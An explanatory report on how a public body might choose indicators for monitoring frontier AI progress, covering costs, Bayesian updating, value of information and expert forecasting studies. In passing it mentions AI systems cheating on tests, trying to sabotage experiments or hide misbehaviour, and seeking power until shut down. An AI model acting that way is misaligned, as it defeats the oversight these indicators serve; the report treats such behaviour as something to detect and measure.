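# Ranking indicators for monitoring frontier AI progress under limited resources

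## What a monitoring body can measure and why it must choose

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these are models that write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and work through long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want to know how fast these systems are improving, so some have set up public monitoring bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, to collect evidence on frontier AI and interpret it for ministers and officials.

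A monitoring body starts from a target question, a large question about AI progress that nobody can yet answer, such as whether AI systems will do most of the work of AI research within two years. Since the body cannot observe the answer, it watches indicators, which are observable things that bear on the target question. It may measure an indicator repeatedly (the score of each new model on a test) or wait for it to resolve once (whether any company halts a project by December).

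A monitoring body can list more indicators than it can afford to measure. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), academic groups and government AI safety institutes that test the newest systems now reach budget limits before technical ones. The article doesn't include any institute's accounts, but the prices it collects make the claim plausible. Besides money, some indicators require expert staff, others a company's cooperation, and others a law that compels disclosure.

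### Five families of indicator

An indicator's timing matters as much as its cost. A leading indicator changes before the development it warns of, early enough for someone to act, while a lagging indicator changes afterwards.

Inputs are the resources that go into making AI. Epoch AI (2026), a research non-profit, tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits, and treats it as an early signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. It also estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to build a model. The first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. It can do all of this without permission from the companies. In 2025 Epoch AI spent $5 million and employed 21 full-time staff,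 though that money also paid for its work on tests, economic models and a newsletter.

However, outside estimates tend to be missing for the recent closed systems that a monitoring body would most want to measure. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for a training-compute figure for each of 62 AI systems. All 35 systems with freely downloadable weights had one, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

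Disclosure rules can supply some of the missing data, but slowly. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, their listing documents showed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Epoch AI paired each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. MiniMax's figures stopped at September 2025, so the matching models were already out by the time outsiders could read the figures. Compute spending may therefore be published too late to serve as a leading indicator, even though the spending itself comes before the models.

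Test results are the most familiar kind of indicator. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, ran nine models once on each of nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for about $40,000. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Repeat runs are needed because, on one benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row.

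Testing also takes a lot of staff time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. METR runs each model about 1,000 times, six per task, and staff then check for runs in which the model cheated. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR first had to time people on the tasks, which cost over $150,000, according to a comment by one of the researchers behind the method under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR says it skips some releases for lack of capacity, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a measurement.

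Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing is worth the expense. He guesses it would cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year", but notes that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling between nine-fold and 900-fold a year. An expensive test today therefore gives warning of abilities that many people will soon be able to afford. Saving money on tests can also mislead, because modest limits on the computing a model may use during a test can make it look weaker than it is, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found on cybersecurity tasks.

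Tests of released models can detect a capability before it spreads widely, but only after companies have it in-house. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, worries that a company could sell products only slightly better than its rivals' while keeping its best model secret. She proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

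Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements to be made inside AI companies. One is the share of research spending that goes on compute instead of people, which should rise if machines are taking over the researchers' work. A company could easily calculate this from its own accounts, but an outsider mostly cannot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies two proprietary figures as among the most informative indicators of automated AI research: the share of code that AI agents write and the rate at which a laboratory gets through experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals released. Such internal figures could change before anything an outsider can see.

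Incidents are cases in which something went wrong. The policy researchers Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, quoted in VentureBeat's *An outline for government regulation of AI*, want governments to track concrete cases of harm from AI at national level. Incidents are a lagging indicator because they record harm that has already happened. But a run of small incidents can be an early sign of a large one, so Chan and colleagues would count the times an AI system inside a company tries to sabotage an experiment or hide its misbehaviour. Somebody has to define what counts as an incident, build a way to detect it and get the company to report it.

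Adoption is people's use of the AI available to them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) examines public documents from ten government-related sources, including Chinese ones, for statistical traces of AI-assisted writing. The signal was close to zero in all ten sources in 2021 but clear in four by 2026. The method requires no special access or legal power, and anyone can repeat it each year on the same sources. The signal lags behind capability because officials can only use models that already exist.

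Nobody seems to have compared the costs of the five families, so the comparison below is a rough judgement from the perspective of a public body outside the companies.

| Family | Money | Expert staff | Access to companies | Legal power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Up to a few million dollars a year | A team of analysts | None for estimates, full for exact figures | Disclosure rules help | Leads, unless publication is slow |
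| Test results | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per round | Engineers, for weeks per model | Needed for unreleased models | Needed only if companies refuse early access | Leads wide use, lags internal models |
| Inside companies | Low for the public body | A few people able to check the figures | Essential | A reporting duty, or voluntary agreements | Leads |
| Incidents | Depends on how many cases it investigates | Investigators | Needed for internal cases | A reporting duty helps a great deal | Lags, though small cases can lead large ones |
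| Adoption | Low when documents are public | A small statistical team | None for public documents | None for public documents | Lags capability |

### How a reading changes a probability

The choice of indicator depends on its cost and on how far a reading would shift the body's estimate of the answer to the target question. A small invented example shows how the second factor works.

Take 100 possible futures, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell today. In 20 of them AI research is mostly automated within two years; call these fast and the other 80 slow. The probability of a fast future is then 20%. Now the monitoring body considers a new test. It expects a high score in half of the fast futures, which makes 10, and in a quarter of the slow ones, which makes 20. If the high score arrives, 30 futures remain, of which 10 are fast, and the probability rises to one in three. If it does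 not arrive, 70 futures remain, again with 10 fast ones among them, and the probability falls to about 14%. This is Bayes' rule, done by counting:

P(fast, given a high score) = 10 / (10 + 20) = 1/3

The probability changed only because "half" differs from "a quarter". Suppose the body instead buys a test on which it expects scores to climb in 18 of the 20 fast futures and 72 of the 80 slow ones. If the scores do climb, 90 futures remain, 18 of them fast, so the probability is still 20%. The chart may look dramatic and the test may have been expensive, but the body has learned nothing about the target question.

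Duplicate tests also waste money, but less visibly. Suppose a second test has the same odds as the first good one, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Two high scores would leave 5 fast futures and 5 slow ones, so the probability of a fast future would rise to 50%. But if the second test reuses the first one's tasks and the two always agree, a second high score leaves the probability at one in three. Of the 71 quantitative observations in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so they provide far less evidence than 52 independent measurements would. Costa calculates that the whole set has the diversity of fewer than two equal-sized sources. He selected the record for a particular analysis, so the proportion need not hold for all evidence on AI.

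### Three reasons to track something

It is tempting to call an indicator "useful" and leave it there, but a monitoring body can have quite different reasons for paying.

An indicator may be worth measuring because some reading of it would change a decision. Suppose a minister will require companies to report on how they automate research once the probability of a fast future passes 30%. The first test above could raise that probability from 20% to 33%, so buying the test might change what the government does. The expected benefit of such changes is the indicator's decision value.

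If the minister's threshold had been 50%, no single result from that test could have changed the decision. A result would still have moved the estimate and helped officials understand the situation a little better. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the target question, whether or not anyone acts differently. It can justify running a test, particularly when nobody knows yet which decisions will come up, but it is different from the value of changing a decision and can rank indicators differently.

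The remaining reason is to keep a long series unbroken. A trend needs comparable measurements, but tests change. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks, and in March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures. Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions. His fitted line implies that a doubling on the old scale went with about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so anyone who joined the two series would see progress speed up partly because the test had changed. Seven systems is a very small sample, and his margin of error runs from barely more than 2-fold to about 2.6-fold. He estimates that METR would need around 31 systems measured on both versions to detect a 10% stretch of the scale reliably.

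Keeping results comparable over time costs money because someone has to run the old test on new models and the new test on old ones, even though the results may not affect any decision this year. The work is also hard to postpone, since companies withdraw old models and a missed measurement may then be impossible to make.

### An open question since 2020

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) includes the choice of indicators in its research agenda. The paper used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part, and 12 of those rated the resulting research questions for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

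One question on the list was which indicators are most useful, with compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance as candidates. The published agenda added the question of how to evaluate the signal each indicator carries for different topics. The experts rated the question 4.10 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, compared with averages of 3.83 and 3.35 across the list. A narrower question, how to judge the quality of a benchmark's signal, scored slightly higher on importance (4.20) but lower on feasibility (3.44). Only eight or nine people rated each of these questions, so small differences in the scores deserve little weight.

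In their agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that extending a trend line is simple, and that the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and also matters to decision-makers. They proposed going back to old technology forecasts and asking policy professionals and executives which ones would have been worth having.

The feasibility scores, though, measure how easy each question would be to research, not what an indicator would cost to collect, and the agenda's question about indicators also omits cost. Six years later, no published study seems to rank indicators by value per unit of cost for a real national body.

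## Choosing indicators for one decision: a worked budget

The method for valuing an indicator is much older than frontier AI. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* in 1966. During the Cold War, Oldham asked in *A Value for Information* whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet missiles or of Soviet interceptors, because the answer affected which intelligence systems to buy. A monitoring body choosing between a new test and a new survey has much the same problem.

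### What a reading is worth

The calculation needs a decision, a short list of possible actions, and a loss for each action in each possible state of the world. Without the indicator, the government takes the action with the lowest expected loss. With the indicator, it can take a different action after each reading. Decision value is the expected loss of the best action without the indicator, minus the expected loss when the action may depend on the reading. In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the true state, *r* for the reading and L(a, s) for the loss:

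V = min_a E[ L(a, s) ] − E_r[ min_a E[ L(a, s) | r ] ]

To calculate the second term, we update the probabilities by Bayes' rule for each possible reading, find the best action under the updated probabilities, and calculate its expected loss. We then average these losses, weighting each by the probability of its reading.

V is zero when no reading would change the best action, a rule that the environmental economics blog Pannell Discussions also applies to environmental indicators. V cannot fall below zero, since the government can always ignore a reading. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove the more general result that an extra observation never lowers decision value. (The price of the observation is a separate matter.)

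An indicator can be worth no more than the value of perfect information. If the government could learn the true state before acting, its expected loss would be E[ min_a L(a, s) ]. The value of perfect information is the saving compared with acting on the starting probabilities alone. It is easy to compute because it depends only on those probabilities and the losses, so a body can work it out before it knows anything about the available indicators.

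### Three indicators and a budget of 3

The numbers in this example are invented. A government must decide whether to prepare for fast automation of AI research, which has a 20% chance of happening. Preparing costs 10 whether or not fast automation happens. Waiting costs 100 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't.

With no further information, preparing has an expected loss of 10 and waiting has an expected loss of 20, so the government prepares. If it knew whether preparing would help, it would prepare only in the 20% of cases where it does, which would reduce the expected loss to 2, so perfect information is worth 8.

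The monitoring body has a budget of 3 and can choose from three indicators, each of which either raises an alarm or does not. The indicators' readings are independent given the true state.

| Indicator | Chance of an alarm if automation is fast | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 3 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 2% | 1 |

Of 1,000 possible futures, 200 are fast and 800 are slow. Indicator A raises an alarm in 180 of the fast futures and 160 of the slow ones. The government prepares in all 340, which costs 3,400. A raises no alarm in the other 20 fast futures and 640 slow ones. Without an alarm, the chance of fast automation is 20 in 660, or 3%, so the government waits. The 20 missed cases cost 2,000. The total is 5,400, or 5.4 per future. The loss without any indicator was 10 per future, so A is worth 4.6.

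B gives an alarm in 220 futures, and preparing in those costs 2,200. It gives no alarm in 60 fast futures and 720 slow ones. In those 780 futures, waiting costs 6,000 and preparing would cost 7,800, so the government waits. The total cost is 8,200, or 8.2 per future, and B is worth 1.8.

C raises no alarm in 100 fast futures and 784 slow ones. Across these futures, waiting would cost 10,000 and preparing would cost 8,840, so the government prepares even without an alarm. It also prepares when C raises an alarm, so C never changes the decision and is worth 0.

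C can't save the government money, even though its alarms are by far the most reliable of the three. The government prepares whenever the chance of fast automation is above 10%, the point at which the two actions cost the same. The chance starts at 20%, so the government would prepare anyway, and an alarm wouldn't change that. An indicator can save money only if its silence lowers the chance below 10%. Silence from A lowers it to 3% and silence from B to about 8%, but silence from C lowers it only to about 11%.

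If the government buys both B and C, it gets no signal from either in 30 fast futures and about 706 slow ones, which puts the chance of fast automation in those futures at 4%. It waits in those futures, at a cost of 3,000, and prepares in the remaining 264 or so, at a cost of about 2,644. The pair is worth 4.36, which is 2.56 more than B alone, even though C is worth nothing on its own.

A body that ranks indicators by value per unit of cost would choose B first, because B gives 1.8 per unit and A about 1.5. The remaining 2 units would be too few for A, so the body would add C, for a total value of 4.36. Spending the whole budget on A would have given 4.6.

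| Purchase | Cost | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.8 |
| B and C | 2 | 4.36 |
| A | 3 | 4.6 |
| A and B | 4 | 5.22 |
| A and C | 4 | 5.37 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 5.37 |

With a budget of 1, the best purchase is B; with 2, B and C; with 3, A alone; and with 4, A and C. A ranked list could not produce this sequence, because a larger budget would only add the next indicator on the list to those already chosen. B has the best value per unit of cost, but it adds less than 0.01 when A and C are already included.

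Whether A beats B and C depends on how costs are treated. Krause and Guestrin distinguish a budget, which only caps spending, from a penalty, which is subtracted from the value of each observation. The example uses a budget, so the unit left over after buying B and C has no value. If the body could spend that unit on anything worth more than 0.24, B and C would be the better purchase. And if costs and losses are measured in the same currency, B and C are worth 2.36 after costs and A only 1.6. A finance ministry would probably want to subtract costs, while an agency that loses any money it doesn't spend may prefer to treat the budget only as a cap.

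The invented numbers are also more exact than real ones would be. If A's false-alarm rate were 24% instead of 20%, its value would fall to 4.28 and the pair would be the better choice even with a fixed budget. Probably no one could estimate a false-alarm rate for an AI indicator to within four percentage points. Still, choosing wrongly between two nearly tied options would lose little value. Buying only B, or buying C without B, would lose much more.

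### Why choosing a set differs from ranking items

Computer scientists call this kind of choice a knapsack problem. The items have different values and weights, and the task is to find the most valuable combination that stays within a bag's weight limit. Ranking items by value per unit of weight can fail even when the value of a combination is just the sum of its items' values. Suppose the limit is 10. An item with weight 1 and value 2 has twice the value per unit of weight of an item with weight 10 and value 10, but packing the small item first leaves no room for the large one.

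The values of indicators don't add up either. B is worth 1.8 alone but adds only 0.62 once A is included, because A already detects most of the fast futures that B would detect. A and B are therefore partly redundant. B and C are complementary, meaning that together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values.

The complementarity depends heavily on the assumption that the two indicators fail independently. If C has the same accuracy but detects only fast futures that B also detects, the value of the pair drops from 4.36 back to 1.8. So a body has to know which indicators fail in the same futures, which is harder to judge than each indicator's accuracy. Tulloch, Chadès and Possingham studied a similar problem in *Accounting for Complementarity to Maximize Monitoring Power for Species Management*, for wildlife managers choosing which species to monitor. Their abstract lists sources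 of uncertainty that include how well species represent one another, the chance that monitoring detects a change, and the chance that management works.

### When a step-by-step choice works

The simplest way to build a set is to buy the best item, recalculate what every other item would now add, and buy the best again. This is the greedy method. It works well when the value of the set shows diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Formally, f is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any item x outside T:

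f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

In words, an item never adds more to the larger set than it would have added to the smaller one.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, if all items cost the same and adding an item never lowers the value of a submodular f, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If the body can buy *k* items, adding all *k* items from the best set to its current set would close the gap in value between the two. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After *k* picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is 25% for two picks and rises towards 37% as *k* grows.

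This guarantee fails when costs are unequal. Feldman and Nutov (2020), in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, explain that buying by value per unit of cost can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value, for the reason shown in the knapsack example above. An easy fix is to compare the greedy set with the best single affordable item and keep the better one. Feldman and Nutov prove that this method always reaches at least 42.7% of the best value, and that its guarantee cannot exceed 46.2%. In the invented example, it correctly picks A. Running the greedy method from every possible starting pair and keeping the best result restores the 63% guarantee.

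All these percentages assume submodularity, but decision value isn't submodular. C adds 0 to an empty set and 2.56 to a set containing B, which violates the inequality. Krause and Guestrin give an even simpler example. Someone can label an object as one of two equally likely types or leave it blank. A correct label gains 1, a wrong one loses 3, and a blank scores 0. Two independent observations are each right three times out of four. After one observation, labelling has an expected gain of 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, which is no better than leaving the object blank. With two, the person labels the object only when the two observations agree, and the expected gain is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. Krause and Guestrin explain that it may take several observations to "convince" someone to change what they do.

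The guarantee does hold for some other measures of value. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) selects sensors by information gain, which has diminishing returns when readings are independent given the true state. That makes it easier to optimise, but in the example C would have positive information gain and still be useless alone.

For a national monitoring body, the lack of a guarantee probably matters less than it sounds. Krause and Guestrin show that computing decision value exactly becomes intractable as the number of observations grows, even when the readings are independent given the true state. This is a serious difficulty in a building with hundreds of sensors. But a shortlist of 15 yes-or-no indicators has only 32,767 possible sets, and an ordinary computer can check them all, so the body doesn't need the time the greedy method saves. It still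 needs the detection rates, the false-alarm rates and the pattern of shared failures, which computation cannot supply.

A body can also save money by buying indicators one at a time and letting each purchase depend on the readings so far, which Krause and Guestrin call a conditional plan. In the invented example, the government prepares after an alarm from B whatever C shows. The body can therefore buy B first and pay for C only if B raises no alarm, which happens 78% of the time. The decision value stays at 4.36, while the expected cost drops from 2 to 1.78. This works only if there is time to wait for one reading before ordering the next.

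Repeated measurements may still have diminishing returns in practice. In a real building, Krause and Guestrin scheduled three sensors that guided the lighting, each of which could take up to ten hourly readings a day. With one reading per sensor, the combined score for comfort and energy use was close to the score with ten. A body that runs the same AI test every month might ask whether running it every quarter would be enough. However, light in a building follows a daily pattern that the researchers could model beforehand, and AI progress has no similar pattern to model.

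### Monitoring budgets in conservation

Conservation researchers have applied this reasoning to monitoring budgets. In *Monitoring does not always count*, McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues (2010) point out that monitoring often takes 10% or more of conservation agencies' multimillion-dollar budgets, and that agencies rarely consider its cost when they decide to monitor. They offer a decision tree of yes-or-no questions because the full calculations are too complex for most managers.

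The tree begins with the objective. The next step is to determine whether the manager understands the threats and the possible actions. If not, the recommendation is research instead of monitoring. If so, the next question is whether the right action depends on the current state of the species or habitat. If it does, and the manager knows what to do in each state, monitoring the state is worthwhile. If the best action is uncertain, the manager should consider learning by trying actions and tracking the results, provided there is enough time and money. If there isn't, and there is no cost-effective way to track results, the manager should choose the most promising action and not monitor.

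McDonald-Madden and colleagues apply the decision tree to three cases. Killer whales off Canada's west coast had declined between 1995 and 2001 for poorly understood reasons, so the recommendation is to find the threats before spending money to confirm the decline. The Florida scrub jay needs shrubs between one and two metres high, and managers burn the vegetation when it grows taller, so the recommendation is to monitor shrub height. For the Tasmanian devil, which suffers from a contagious facial tumour, the best response was unclear, but there was money for several years of work. The recommendation is to remove animals in rounds and track the disease, so that managers learn which approach works.

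These cases illustrate the method but do not test it. McDonald-Madden and colleagues do not calculate a budget, and they say they are not trying to settle how much to invest in any of the three species. They also leave out monitoring for other purposes, such as legal duties. Bennett (2018) comes closer to a budget calculation. The method presented there chooses which of several species or habitat patches to monitor before acting, and it explicitly includes the cost of monitoring, though its case studies were simulations. According to Bennett, applied ecologists had until then demonstrated value of information only on single decisions.

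*How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, a 2025 review by Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues, reports that some conservation institutions spend nearly half their budgets on monitoring. The formal studies so far suggest that this money rarely does more for conservation than the same amount spent on direct management. Some agencies keep studying threatened species well past the point where more data could change a decision. Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013), in *Counting the books while the library burns*, describe cases in which people monitored species until they went extinct, and argue that every monitoring programme needs a plan for action.

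It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. A manager who knows that burning helps scrub jays has a good alternative use for the money, whereas governments know much less about which responses to AI progress would work. But the need for a plan does carry over. The calculation in the invented example was possible only because the government had already decided what it would do after each reading.

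Helmstedt and colleagues also list 15 reasons for monitoring, including basic research, public awareness and building support for new policies, and argue that value-of-information studies overlook many of them. They describe the science of how much to invest in monitoring as "in its infancy".

### Scoring by weighted criteria

Many bodies will not have the probabilities or the losses that decision value requires. A cheaper alternative is to score each indicator on several criteria, give each criterion a weight and add up:

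score = (weight 1 × score on criterion 1) + (weight 2 × score on criterion 2) + …

An expert panel can supply the scores, much as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' panel did for research questions. McDonald-Madden and colleagues mention another shortcut, which is to multiply an option's benefit by its probability of success and divide by its cost.

Suppose that a panel scores A, B and C from 1 to 5. (These scores are invented as well.)

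| Indicator | Detection | Few false alarms | Low cost | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on detection, 10% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With equal weights the order is B, C, A, and with a heavy weight on detection it is A, B, C. The method doesn't show which weights are right. In the decision-value calculation, the costs of preparing and waiting determine how much each criterion matters. If preparing cost 30 instead of 10, the government would wait by default, an alarm could change its decision, and C alone would be worth about 6.5 instead of 0. But C's accuracy and cost would stay the same, so a panel using these criteria would have no reason to change its scores.

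Scoring also treats each indicator separately. Two nearly identical tests would get almost the same score, so a body that buys from the top of the list could easily pay for both. A panel can reduce this problem by scoring packages, such as "A alone" against "B and C", but it still has to notice which indicators belong together.

On the other hand, a panel can credit things the decision-value formula ignores, such as keeping a long series unbroken or meeting a legal duty. It can also rank indicators before anyone has said which decision they should serve, but the body then has to hope that the panel and the eventual decision-maker have similar views of what is important.

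A panel could combine the two methods by scoring a long list of indicators to cut it to about ten, then estimating detection and false-alarm rates for those ten, along with any failures they are likely to share. Ten indicators form 1,023 possible sets, few enough to compare them all. The first cut is the risky step, because a panel that scores indicators one at a time may discard one like C before considering it alongside B.

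## Ranking warning signs by expert forecasts: the conditional trees study

The worked budget took every detection and false-alarm rate as given. Few indicators of AI progress have a long enough record to calculate these rates, so someone has to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to collect such estimates from experts and skilled forecasters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which produced a list of possible warning signs about AI and a number for how informative each one is.

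The study's target question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. A monitoring body would probably choose a nearer and less drastic target, but the method works for any yes-or-no question.

### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or its risks and three were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events over a year or two. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would greatly raise it if they happened by about 2030, 2050 and 2070. Interviewees could only name events they considered at least 10% likely. They then picked the best candidate for each date and estimated the probability of extinction if that event happened. The researchers drew the answers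 as a branching diagram, which they call a conditional tree.

Most of these ideas were too vague to check, so a team of writers turned them into questions with exact criteria. The final set had 75 questions, though the appendix marks some as unfinished. For example, one expert imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of control over their own lives, perhaps through a blacklist, with an inadequate response from society. The answer to the resulting question is "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030. One is that AI systems stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Anyone could check that, but the writers left out the inadequate response.

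Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The researchers used these quick judgements to choose a shortlist, then added two random questions from the bottom half to check the screening. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk took a shorter survey with three or six questions each, so only four to six experts rated each question.

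For comparison, the researchers took ten questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where members of the public make forecasts. They selected the questions mainly by the number of people taking part. The superforecasters rated these ten questions and 13 interview questions in detail.

Everyone gave two numbers for each question: the probability that the event happens, and the probability of extinction if it does. Together with the person's overall probability of extinction, these fix the probability of extinction if the event does not happen. With U for the target and c for the warning sign:

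P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U | not c)

### Entropy and information gain

The next step was to turn these probabilities into a measure of how informative a question is. The measure starts from entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in a probability, counted in bits. Someone who gives a yes-or-no question a 50% chance has one bit of uncertainty about it, and someone who is sure of the answer has none. For any probability p:

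H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a monitoring body thinks the answer to its target question is 10% likely to be yes. The entropy of that forecast is 0.469 bits. Learning the answer would remove all of that uncertainty, so no indicator can provide more than 0.469 bits of information about the answer on average.

Now suppose that a warning sign is 20% likely. If it occurs, the target becomes 30% likely, and if it doesn't, 5% likely. (These numbers are invented, but they fit together: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new probability q has moved from an old probability p:

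D(q, p) = q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

It can be read as the penalty that a forecaster should expect for sticking to p when q is right, if the scoring rule is logarithmic. The move from 10% to 30% gives 0.222 bits, and the move from 10% to 5% gives 0.024 bits. Information gain is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits

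Dividing by the maximum of 0.469 gives 13.6%. McCaslin and colleagues rank their questions by this figure, which they call the percent of maximum.

A dramatic sign that almost certainly won't occur scores poorly on this measure. If the sign in the example were 1% likely instead of 20%, and still raised the target's probability to 30%, it would score only about 0.002 bits, or 0.5% of the maximum.

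Information can increase uncertainty. In the example, the body becomes less certain when the sign occurs, because the probability rises from 10% to 30%, which is closer to an even chance. Entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits. When the sign does not occur, entropy falls to 0.286 bits. Averaged over both answers, entropy falls by 0.064 bits, which equals the expected divergence. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates the fall in entropy with the divergence for a single answer, but they are equal only on average.

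The study needs the percent of maximum because the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, while the experts put it at 17%. Someone at 0.25% has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove, compared with 0.658 for someone at 17%, so a comparison in bits would make nearly every question look worthless to the superforecasters. A ratio also avoids errors caused by mixing up logarithm bases. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the same method, includes a program that labels its output as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so it would give 0.019 for the example above instead of 0.064. The percent of maximum is the same in any base, as long as both of its parts use the same one.

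### What the two groups found informative

The table lists the five interview questions and the five website questions that the superforecasters found most informative. The figures are averages of each person's percent of maximum. A dash means the experts were not asked.

| Question | Origin | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
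| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, money or similar | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that seeks power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| OpenAI announces that it can align superintelligence | Websites | 2027 | 0.28% | – |
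| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Websites | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Websites | 2060 | 0.23% | – |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam | Websites | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The United States limits computing capacity | Websites | 2050 | 0.13% | – |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as those from the websites (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

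Even with a ninefold advantage, the interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum, so a superforecaster who learned the answer to a typical one would expect to remain almost as uncertain about extinction as before.

The comparison also favours the interviews, because most of their questions had already been screened for informativeness, whereas the website questions had only been popular. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the websites are not meant to find informative questions. So the result is decent evidence that popularity is a poor guide to what a monitoring body should watch, but weaker evidence that hour-long interviews are needed to do better. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a 2023 forecasting event where people rated questions without knowing whether a human or a language model had written them.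 On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. The test was tiny and its example concerned marriage in 2050, but if the result held for questions about AI, generating candidate questions could take little effort.

The experts found different questions informative. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. (An aligned AGI is an artificial general intelligence that reliably does what its developers intend.) The same question scored only 0.37% among the superforecasters, who would slightly lower their estimate of the risk if there were no aligned AGI by then. McCaslin and colleagues sensibly suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this outcome as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist.

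Both groups gave fairly high scores to concrete harms from AI. McCaslin and colleagues cautiously infer that governments that mostly track capabilities and investment may be overrating those signals as warnings of existential risk. That would be an argument for moving some money from tests to incident reporting. However, the revenue question is a nearly pure investment signal, and the superforecasters ranked it third.

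A more basic problem with using these scores to plan monitoring is that events close to the outcome tend to reveal more about it but leave less time to act. The experts found the questions for 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63% (p = .043). The superforecasters' top question, whether AI would kill a million people, is an extreme case because governments would notice such an event without a monitoring body.

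### How much rests on one person

The ranking within each list is much less reliable than the comparison between the lists. After correcting for multiple comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions in either group. They present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn readers not to rely on them heavily.

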